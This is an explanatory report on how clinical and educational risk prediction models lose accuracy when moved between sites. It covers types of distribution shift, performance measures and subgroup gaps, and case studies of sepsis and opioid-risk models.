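# Distribution shift between sites in clinical and educational prediction models, and its effect on subgroup performance

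## What can change when a prediction model moves to a new site

A risk prediction model is a rule that turns a hospital's or school's records about a person into the probability of some future event. Developers fit the rule to past records with known outcomes, then apply it to people whose outcomes are not yet known. The recorded facts are the features, written x. The outcome is y, which equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Staff usually use a threshold to decide when to act on the probability. For example, a hospital might phone every discharged patient whose predicted risk exceeds 20%.

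Hospital readmission is a standard target for clinical prediction models. Under the *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* of Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, a readmission is an unplanned return within 30 days of discharge from the initial stay. A model might predict it from age, diagnoses, laboratory results and earlier admissions. In education, a common target is first-year dropout. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (Gardner, Yu and colleagues, 2023) predicted whether first-year students at four US public universities would enrol at the same university the following fall, using their academic history, demographics, course load and planned majors.

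The source site provides the data used to train a model, and the target site is where the model is used. Lasko, Strobl and Stead recount in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) that Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, and that it failed on outside data. Some twenty years later Tim de Dombal, another pioneer, doubted that data from one site could ever yield a diagnostic engine that worked at others. Lasko and colleagues count the same hospital at a later date as a different site, because its patients and practices will have changed. There is less evidence from education about how models perform at new sites, because most retention studies stay within a single institution, according to *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction* (2026).

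### Two ways to write the same distribution

Let P(x, y) be the joint distribution at a site, meaning how often each combination of features and outcome occurs there. Probability theory allows two ways of writing it:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The joint distribution of features x and outcome y is P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y). The first product multiplies how common the features are by the chance of the outcome given those features. The second multiplies the outcome rate by the chance of the features among people with that outcome. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025) studies models that predict whether a pupil will get the next exercise right. It names each kind of shift after the term in this equation that changes, and clinical papers do much the same. A prediction model estimates P(y|x), so how well it works at a new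 site depends heavily on whether P(y|x) is the same there.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Under covariate shift, P(x) differs between the sites while P(y|x) stays the same. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. In education, the new campus might have many more part-time students, each as likely to leave as a part-time student with the same record at the original campus. A model that captured P(y|x) perfectly would need no change, but real models are imperfect. A model that is too simple for the true relationship fits best for the kinds of people most common at the source site, and Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that performance is not guaranteed for kinds of people missing from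 the source data.

Covariate shift is also easy to misdiagnose. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that loses accuracy at a second hospital, where the inputs clearly have a different distribution. The team tries importance weighting, which trains the model with extra weight on source patients who resemble the target's, but performance barely improves. The two hospitals turn out to use different monitoring equipment, which would give different readings for the same patient. P(x) has changed, but so has the relation between the recorded vital signs and sepsis, and the solution is to calibrate the measurements.

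In label shift, the outcome rate P(y) differs between sites, while P(x|y), the distribution of features among people with a given outcome, stays the same. For example, a disease may be more common around one hospital than another but cause the same symptoms at both. Similarly, two schools may have different dropout rates even though the pupils who drop out show the same pattern of absences and failed tests.

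A change in the outcome rate alone still alters every individual's risk. Write π for the outcome rate, and recall that a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule then gives, for any features x,

odds at target = odds at source × [π_target/(1 − π_target)] ÷ [π_source/(1 − π_source)]

If 10% of patients return to the source hospital and 20% to the target, the odds multiplier is 2.25. A patient with a 20% risk at the source has odds of 0.25, which become 0.5625 at the target, a risk of 36%. Multiplying every patient's odds by 2.25 corrects the predictions without changing how patients are ranked. Label shift therefore also changes P(y|x), and differs from the outcome shift described below only in that it changes every patient's odds by the same factor.

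Unequal outcome rates are weak evidence of label shift. In Gardner and colleagues' data, first-year retention ranges from 57% at the smallest university to 98% at the largest. That could be label shift, but it could just as well be covariate shift if the universities admit students with different preparation and finances, because a change in P(x) usually changes P(y) too. Castro and colleagues approach such cases by asking about the direction of causation. A stable P(x|y) is plausible when the outcome produces the features, as a disease produces the appearance of a scan. When the features come first, as school grades and family income come before dropping out, a stable P(y|x) is the more natural assumption. Medical records tend to contain both kinds of features. Lasko and colleagues argue that disease rates vary from place to place because the causes of disease, such as diet or exposure to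 medication, vary in prevalence. P(x|y) is therefore unlikely to stay the same across sites if the records include a cause such as smoking as well as a symptom such as cough.

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), which deals with estimating outcome rates when the target's outcomes are unknown, concludes that, under its assumptions, label shift and covariate shift cannot be distinguished from the data alone. Some shifts fit both definitions, according to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023). This happens, for instance, when the features fully determine the outcome, because a risk of exactly 0 or 1 stays the same whatever the multiplier.

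### Outcome, measurement and compound shift

Outcome shift means that P(y|x) differs between the two sites, so people with the same features have different risks. Many papers call this concept shift or concept drift, and some add the condition that P(x) stays fixed. For example, a hospital that sends a nurse to every heart-failure patient after discharge will readmit fewer of them than other hospitals would readmit among patients with the same records. A university that gives emergency grants to students who fall behind on fees will keep some whose records look like those of students who drop out of other universities.

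Sometimes the underlying process is the same at both sites, but the risk for a given record differs because the record omits a relevant variable. Suppose that, among patients with identical records, 30% of those who live alone and 10% of the rest return to hospital, and that these rates hold everywhere. If 20% of these patients live alone at the source and 60% at the target, the risk given the record is 14% at the source and 22% at the target. This is outcome shift, but it would be covariate shift if the record included whether the patient lives alone. The category therefore depends on which variables the hospital records.

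A well-known 1997 model predicted death among hospital patients with pneumonia. Those with asthma did better than others because they tended to go straight to intensive care. The model's developers wanted to know which patients could safely go home, where asthma would raise the risk. The problem looks like outcome shift, but it is a mismatch between the risk the model predicted and the risk its users needed to know. Lasko and colleagues describe this mismatch in reply to later commentators who blamed distorted data, and add that changing the model's weight for asthma, as one group did, leaves it in place.

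Measurement shift occurs when the two sites use the same name for a variable but record, code or extract it differently. Body mass index may come from a clinic's scales at one site and from the patient's own estimate at another. Hospitals that share LOINC, a standard list of codes for laboratory tests, sometimes give equivalent tests different codes. Protocols and test manufacturers can also differ, as Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) point out in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*. Which tests doctors order, and when, varies with local training and insurance rules. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, treat these ordering habits as a separate source of shift, because a missing test often reflects a doctor's judgement that the patient did not need it.

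Such changes can greatly worsen a model's performance. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) rebuilt two commercial sepsis models from their published feature lists and tracked their performance over the years in one hospital's data. AUROC, a measure of ranking defined below, fell by 0.08 to 0.20 for the models built from one of these lists. A major cause was the 2015 switch from the ICD-9 international diagnosis codes to their successor, ICD-10. Retraining without the codes reduced the drop by 0.15.

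In education, sites often define the outcome differently. The definition of dropout, for example, varies considerably between institutions, according to *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024). Gardner and colleagues counted a student who transferred to another university as lost, but a university that tracked transfers separately would label the same student differently. They spent a year on a common format for four universities' records and had to discard features whose local definitions they could not reconcile.

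Measurement shift is easily mistaken for a change in the people. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and Li (2021) followed a model for hospital-acquired infections from its test on past records into live use in 2020–21, when one would naturally suspect changes in the patients of causing any drop in performance. The model's AUROC fell slightly from 0.778. Most of the drop came from changes in how the hospital's computers accessed, extracted and transformed the data, and little came from changes in patients or care.

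Compound shift is several of these together, and Butler and colleagues consider it the normal case in healthcare. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, illustrate it with a new imaging device. The device produces different pictures, and if it is more available to some demographic groups than to others, it also changes who gets a scan and how ill they are. A school counterpart would be a college that enrols older students, offers them evening tutoring and counts credits in its own way. (Schrouff and colleagues use "covariate shift" and "label shift" for any direct effect of the site on the features or the outcome, and add the word "exclusive" for the narrower senses given above.)

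Identifying the type of shift matters because each type needs its own remedy. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) reports that corrections which work for differences between scanners fail when disease prevalence changes. However, finding many differences between two populations does not prove that several types of shift caused a drop in performance. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), a readmission model's accuracy fell from 70% among general patients to 53% among heart-failure patients. Nearly every variable had a significantly different average, but a formula that splits a performance drop into parts attributed most of the drop to covariate shift.

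### Measures of performance

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the usual performance measures to a real transfer of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data on 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones.

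Accuracy is the share of people whom the model classifies correctly, which here is (414 + 296)/894, or 79%. It gives a missed cancer and a needless operation the same weight, and it depends heavily on the outcome rate. Predicting that nobody drops out is 98% accurate at the university with 98% retention and 57% accurate at the university with the lowest retention, but it identifies no student who needs help at either.

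The model missed 20 of the 434 women with cancer, a false negative rate of 5%, and flagged 164 of the 460 without cancer, a false positive rate of 36%. Reporting these rates separately solves accuracy's main problem, but both change with the threshold, and neither gives the probability that a flagged woman has cancer. That probability, the positive predictive value, was 72% in this group, but it would be 23% with the same error rates and a cancer rate of 10%. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, also warns that predictive values fluctuate with the disease rate of each cohort.

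AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave it unchanged, but every woman would then be advised against advanced surgery. A pooled AUROC can also be above 0.5 when a model doesn't distinguish between people within a group. For example, if a model gives every member of one group a risk of 30% and everyone else 10%, and those are the true average rates, its AUROC is above 0.5 overall but exactly 0.5 inside each group.

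AUROC compares people with the outcome to people without it, so pure label shift does not change it. This makes it useful for telling label shift from other kinds of shift. In the platform data of Lee and colleagues, the share of correct answers fell from 73% in 2019–20 to 66% in 2023–24. AUROC also fell as the models aged, by about 0.03 for the most stable model and 0.17 for the least stable, so something besides the rate of correct answers had changed. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to concept drift, which is plausible, though a changing mix of pupils could account for part of it.

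Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the people with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20% should have the outcome. The crudest check compares totals. ADNEX's probabilities implied about 353 malignant tumours, but there were 434, or 23% more, so the model underestimated risk in the new population despite its excellent ranking of patients by risk. A model that gives everyone the average risk is calibrated but useless. Agreement in total can also hide errors that cancel out across groups. If a model predicts an average risk of 15% in every group, but the true rates are 13% in a group that makes up 80% of patients and 23% in the remaining 20%, the predicted and observed totals match.

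One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX to the new patients, its predicted probabilities improved but its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. The recalibrated model flagged more women, so it detected more cancers but also raised more false alarms, and a false alarm lowers accuracy as much as a missed cancer does.

The subgroup gap is the difference in a performance measure between the best-served and worst-served subgroups. Gardner and colleagues use a version called the AUC Gap, the largest difference in AUROC between any two groups studied. A gap does not measure the level of performance, and it narrows if the best-served group gets worse. It also depends on the measure and on how the analyst defines the groups, so a gap of 5 points means little unless both are stated.

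### How a fall of 2 points can contain a fall of 14

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a readmission model with an overall accuracy of 85% at hospital A and 83% at hospital B. Few hospitals would worry about that. But suppose the patients fall into a larger and a smaller group, in the same proportions at both hospitals, with these accuracies:

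| Group | Share of patients | Accuracy at source | Accuracy at target | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 80% | 86% | 87% | +1 |
| Smaller | 20% | 81% | 67% | −14 |
| Everyone | 100% | 85% | 83% | −2 |

Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of patients. The larger group makes up 80% of patients at both sites, and the smaller group 20%. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.80 × 86 + 0.20 × 81 = 85% at the source and 0.80 × 87 + 0.20 × 67 = 83% at the target. Per 1,000 patients, the model's errors fall from 112 to 104 in the larger group and rise from 38 to 66 in the smaller group. The accuracy gap between the groups widens from 5 percentage points to 20.

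The smaller a group is, the more its accuracy can fall with little effect on overall accuracy. If everyone else's accuracy stays the same, a 2-point overall fall could reflect a 10-point fall in a group that makes up 20% of patients or a 40-point fall in one that makes up 5%. Overall accuracy can also change when no group's accuracy does. If accuracy stays at the source values of 86% for the larger group and 81% for the smaller one, raising the smaller group's share from 20% to 40% lowers overall accuracy from 85% to 84%.

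### Sampling error in subgroup figures

The obvious response is to report every measure for every group. Small groups make this harder than it sounds. An accuracy p measured on n people has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error, of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 67% measured on 100 people has a standard error of √(0.67 × 0.33/100) = 0.047, or about 5 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 58% to 76%. ADNEX's accuracy of 79% on 894 women has an interval of 77% to 82%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many people.

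An estimated change between two sites is even less certain, because both figures have sampling error. If the smaller group's 81% and 67% each come from 100 people, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, and the 95% interval for the fall runs from roughly 2 to 26 points. The data would barely rule out no change and wouldn't show whether the harm is slight or severe. Error rates are the least certain, because each is calculated from only part of the group. Among 100 patients with a readmission rate of 15%, the false negative rate is calculated from the 15 who were readmitted, so a measured rate of 40% has a standard error of 13 points.

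Chance alone also produces a subgroup gap. If a model is exactly 80% accurate for each of four groups, and each group is measured on 100 people, the best and worst measured accuracies will still differ by about 8 points on average. The expected gap grows with more groups. A gap of that size in small samples is therefore not evidence for or against equal treatment.

### Unequal performance without a faulty model

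A performance gap between subgroups does not necessarily mean that the model is flawed, even with unlimited data. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, using an ideal model that returns the true probability of the outcome for everyone. They examine covariate, label and outcome shift between subgroups of one population, as well as presentation shift (people with the same outcome have different features in different groups) and mixtures of these. The ideal model is not guaranteed to perform equally well across subgroups in any of these settings.

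Suppose students come in two kinds, clear cases with a 5% risk of dropping out and borderline cases with a 40% risk, and that these risks hold in every group. The best yes-or-no prediction is "stays" for everybody, which is right for 95% of the clear cases and 60% of the borderline ones. That prediction is 91.5% accurate in a group with 90% clear cases, but 77.5% accurate in a group split evenly between the two kinds. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the second group having more borderline students, and retraining on the same features would not close it. Lasko and colleagues note that a model may also do better at a new site simply because easy cases are more common there.

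Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation to separate such effects from others. The analyst picks a variable to hold constant, such as the features, and weights the whole population so that this variable has the same distribution as in the subgroup. Performance in the weighted population is then the benchmark for the subgroup. In the example, weighting all students to an even split of clear and borderline cases gives a benchmark of 77.5%, the same as the second group's actual accuracy, so the mix of cases explains the whole gap. For a model that does not use group membership as an input, holding the features constant explains the gap under covariate shift, holding the outcome constant explains it under label shift, and neither explains it under outcome shift.

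On US census data, the method showed that features explained much of the performance difference between racial and ethnic groups when the models predicted income above $50,000. Features generally did not explain the differences when the models predicted enrolment in public health insurance. For that task, knowing a person's group also improved the predictions for nearly every group.

A serious and acknowledged weakness of the check is that a bad model can pass it. If the model wrongly predicts dropout for every borderline student in both groups, its accuracy on those students falls to 40%, and the second group's accuracy and the weighted benchmark both fall to 67.5%. The evaluation again attributes the whole gap to the mix of cases, although a better model would improve accuracy in both groups, most of all in the second. An accuracy of 67% in a small group could thus reflect chance, a harder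 population, a poor model or some combination of these. Comparing it with the accuracy of a model fitted to that group's own data would help to distinguish a harder population from a poor model.

All of this assumes that the records represent the people the model will serve. If some members of a group reach hospital only when very ill, the evaluation covers only those who arrived. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that such selection may invalidate both the plain and the controlled subgroup figures, unless the analyst can state how the selection works.

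## Sepsis alerts used at many hospitals

Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Its developers used data on 405,000 visits or stays (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) from three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model is a penalized logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from a patient's record and converts the total into a risk, with a penalty that discourages large weights. It gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

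### The first version at Michigan and elsewhere

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

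At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity (the share of true cases flagged) of 33%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model was also poorly calibrated. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis, so the alerts could have sped up treatment for only 183.

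Epic disputed the findings and argued that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses. But a higher threshold would also miss more cases, and neither raising the threshold nor correcting for Michigan's sepsis rate would raise the AUROC.

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's performance at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters from 2020 to 2022. The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. One possible reason is that sepsis is hard to distinguish from other signs of illness in very sick patients (relayed in Malcom, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

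*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026), by researchers at the US health system Northwell Health, pooled 22 studies of several Epic tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 for the sepsis model and 0.70 for the readmission model, both below the confidence intervals Epic had reported, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The studies differed so much in design and population that 0.65 is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models.

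A sepsis alert that performs worse than its vendor reported may still be useful. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports such a shortfall at two children's emergency departments, but children with sepsis got their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner after the alert went live. Other changes in care could have contributed, since this was a before-and-after comparison.

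### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, using one definition of sepsis throughout. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory in Atlanta and 0.92 at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. The old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

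With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, most alerts were still false, and between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. The threshold that achieved this was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts than it expected or miss far more cases. The results exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic considers these early scores unreliable. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases.

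All four systems had tuned the model before using it, so the study cannot show how well the model transfers without tuning. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested an untuned copy at three Boston-area hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.86 over 31,951 hospitalizations, within the range of the tuned copies. The two studies used different hospitals, so comparing their results does not show how much tuning helps.

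### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Sepsis Watch, from Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements in time order. Its developers trained it on records from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applied it to past records of 205,005 encounters in 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. AUROC was 0.919 and 0.906 at the emergency departments of two hospitals, and 0.960 and 0.928 at two standalone ones.

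It is hard to tell whether Sepsis Watch lost anything in the move. The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives three AUROCs for the original model: 0.882 in internal validation, 0.943 on a later group of patients and, in the discussion, 0.83. (It also reverses the nine-hospital result for Epic's model, placing the worse performance at hospitals with less sepsis.)

Sepsis Watch had high AUROCs, but the share of sepsis cases it caught differed widely between departments. With each threshold set so that 20% of alerts were correct, it caught 76% of cases at the largest department but only 27% at the one with the AUROC of 0.960. A likely reason is that sepsis was rarer there, which makes it harder to keep 20% of alerts correct.

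The Summa and Michigan evaluations used different definitions of sepsis, counted different scores and covered different kinds of patients. The gap between about 0.92 for Sepsis Watch at Summa and 0.63 for Epic's first version at Michigan is therefore only weak evidence that Sepsis Watch transfers well and Epic's first version does not.

### Which cases and which scores count

Summa counted a patient as having sepsis if the record showed two signs of inflammation (such as fever or a fast heart rate), an order for a blood culture and evidence of organ damage. Michigan counted patients who either met surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or had a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Epic had relied on billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition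 of onset and timing, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the definition matters. They trained the second version of Epic's model locally at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and tested it on 198,494 later encounters. AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, which requires signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. It was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the research definition used in training, which requires suspected infection and worsening organ function. It was 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition, which focuses on patients with sustained antibiotic treatment. Summa's definition resembles Medicare's and Michigan's drew partly on the CDC's,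 so the definitions may well have favoured Sepsis Watch. However, Dutta and colleagues' AUROCs varied by 0.09 across definitions, less than a third of the difference between Summa and Michigan.

The choice of which scores to count can matter more. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, using the highest score from each. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they stopped once the patient met the sepsis criteria, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they stopped at the first sign of treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Because the model used antibiotics as an input, a score could rise because a doctor already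 suspected sepsis.

The figures of 0.87 and 0.62 came from the same model and the same patients, but a hospital that saw the first as the vendor's result and the second as its own would suspect a shift between sites. Epic's reported range of 0.76 to 0.83 lies between the two, so differences in definition and timing could explain the shortfall at Michigan without any difference between hospitals. Confirming this would require rerunning Epic's own test.

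The second version depends less on what clinicians already suspect. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for poor circulation), AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no fall under Sepsis-3 when they excluded scores after cultures or antibiotics, but a fall from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores after the first lactate test. Valan and colleagues don't report this comparison for Sepsis Watch. Clinicians' suspicions may account for part of its high AUROC, because its inputs include medications and Summa's definition of sepsis includes a culture order.

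Using each patient's highest score creates another problem, because patients who stay longer have more chances of a high score. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this usually makes a model look better than it is, since most patients without sepsis go home within hours. When they assessed predictions hour by hour instead, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one reduced it further to 0.53, perhaps because early false alarms suppressed later, better-timed alerts.

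Among Michigan's inpatients, the bias could lower the model's measured performance. In Kamran and colleagues' data, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while half of those with sepsis met the criteria within about 5 hours. The patients without sepsis therefore had much longer to reach a high score by chance. The Summa evaluation covered only the first 36 hours of each encounter.

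Performance can still fall sharply when the evaluation method stays the same. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) applied an intensive-care model from a US dataset to Berlin data, and its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Scoring each Berlin patient once, six hours before onset, gave 0.61. Some of the drop between sites may reflect measurement shift in the outcome, because the Berlin records lacked culture results and the researchers inferred infection from three days of antibiotics.

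### How case mix alone changes AUROC

Suppose that every patient has a true sepsis risk of either 2% or 20%, and that the model knows which. Nobody could build a better model from the same information, yet its AUROC depends on how many patients are in each class:

| Patients at high risk | Sepsis rate | Share of septic patients at high risk | Share of other patients at high risk | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
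| 10% | 3.8% | 53% | 8% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 11.0% | 91% | 45% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 18.2% | 99% | 88% | 0.55 |

Take 1,000 patients, half in each class. The high-risk class contains 100 patients who develop sepsis and 400 who do not, and the low-risk class contains 10 and 490. High-risk patients thus make up 100/110 = 91% of those with sepsis and 400/890 = 45% of the rest. If ties count as half, AUROC with two classes is

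0.5 + (0.91 − 0.45)/2 = 0.73

In the third row, 90% of patients are at high risk, and AUROC falls to 0.55 because most patients without sepsis have the same score as nearly all of those with it. P(y|x) is the same in every row, so this is covariate shift, and the model remains perfectly calibrated. A higher sepsis rate is not enough to cause the fall, since the rate nearly triples between the first two rows while AUROC barely changes.

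Dutta and colleagues saw this pattern, which they call risk compression, in real patients. The AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 for all patients, including the 68% whom the emergency department sent home, but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. Summa's test included all adults who came to its emergency departments and stayed at least an hour, whereas Michigan's included only hospitalized patients, among whom sepsis is harder to pick out. Case mix also affects the number of alerts. Across 24 hospitals, alerts from Epic's model jumped when COVID-19 arrived, even though cancelled surgeries had reduced patient numbers, as Michigan Medicine reported in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts*.

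The effects of definition, timing and case mix overlap, so their sizes cannot be added together. Together they could plausibly produce most of the difference between 0.63 and 0.92 even if the two models were equally good. However, Epic's first version does seem weak, because the second version outperformed it on the same patients at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites. A fair comparison with Sepsis Watch would require running both companies' models on the same patients, which Valan and colleagues could not do because they lacked access to Epic's model.

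### Results by subgroup

The 2021 Michigan validation, the nine-hospital study and the Northwell review report their main results for whole populations, not by age, sex or race. The other studies give some subgroup results at the target site but do not compare them with results for the same groups at the source site, so they cannot show whether moving a model widened any subgroup gap.

The preprint reports that Sepsis Watch performed similarly for Black and White patients at each department. It describes this as robust performance "across demographic subgroups", which is too broad a conclusion from a comparison of two racial groups.

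Wong and colleagues checked the second version of Epic's sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. AUROC was closely related to each group's sepsis rate, and they saw no major departures from that trend. Dutta and colleagues' figures look similar. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients, of whom 2.1% had sepsis, and 0.88 for White patients, of whom 3.3% did. Case mix could explain such differences, but AUROC does not show how many cases the model misses in each group.

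Tuttle and colleagues do report missed cases, and their results look quite different. With a single threshold of 25 for all ages, the untuned model caught 35% of sepsis cases among patients under 34 and 67% among those over 69, although its AUROC was higher for the younger group (0.87 against 0.75). It also raised false alarms for 32% of the older patients without sepsis, compared with under 1% of the younger ones. The 35% figure is based on only 54 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 48%, but even the top of that range is well below 67%.

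The model caught 60% of sepsis cases among Black patients and 63% among White patients. There were only 77 cases among Black patients, too few to rule out a gap of 10 points.

The way these studies identify sepsis could hide a further disparity. Wong and colleagues note that their definition counts only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. If clinicians miss sepsis more often in one group, those cases will count as sepsis-free, and a model that also fails to flag them will appear correct.

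## An opioid-risk model moved from Stanford to the Veterans Health Administration

Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, compared subgroup results at the source and target sites, which none of the sepsis studies did. The model predicts prolonged opioid use after surgery. The source was Stanford's patient records, and the target was the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the largest integrated health system in the US.

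Both cohorts consist of adults who had surgery between 2008 and 2019 and received an opioid within 30 days before or after it. The outcome is at least one new opioid prescription between 90 and 180 days after surgery. The model is a lasso logistic regression, a penalized regression that drops many features altogether. Its inputs are demographics, diagnoses, procedures, measurements and drugs recorded before the operation. The study had three stages:

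| Stage | Training data | Test data | Outcome rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% of Stanford's 41,929 patients | The other Stanford patients | 14.7% | 0.74 |
| 2 | Same model, unchanged | All 397,150 VHA patients | 34.3% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 80% of the VHA patients | The other VHA patients | about 34% | 0.82 |

### Why one measure fell and another rose

Between the first two stages, AUROC fell, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) rose from 0.37 to 0.53, averaged over the subgroups. The curve plots precision (positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome) against recall (sensitivity) as the threshold changes. A larger area is better.

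Precision depends heavily on the outcome rate. Suppose each site sets a threshold that catches 60% of the patients with prolonged use, and that this also flags 26% of the other patients at Stanford and 31% at the VHA. (AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.70 imply roughly these rates if the scores follow bell curves.) Among 1,000 Stanford patients, the model flags 88 of the 147 with the outcome and 222 of the 853 without it, so its precision is 28%. Among 1,000 VHA patients, it flags 206 of the 343 with the outcome and 204 of the 657 without it, so its precision is 50%. Its alerts are correct far more often at the VHA because prolonged use is more common there, even though the model is worse at telling patients apart.

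A model that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 everywhere, but its AUPRC equals the share of positive cases, as *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) explains. That baseline rose from about 0.15 at Stanford to 0.34 at the Veterans Health Administration, so the higher AUPRC there doesn't show that the model performed better. *The Skeletal Oncology Research Group Machine Learning Algorithm (SORG-MLA)* reports an AUPRC of 0.34 for another US opioid model, tested on 3,495 knee-replacement patients in Taiwan. That is about ten times the baseline, because only 114 of those patients had the outcome. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) concludes that whether a measure should depend on prevalence varies with the context. Here, the dependence makes it harder to compare a model's performance at two sites with different outcome rates.

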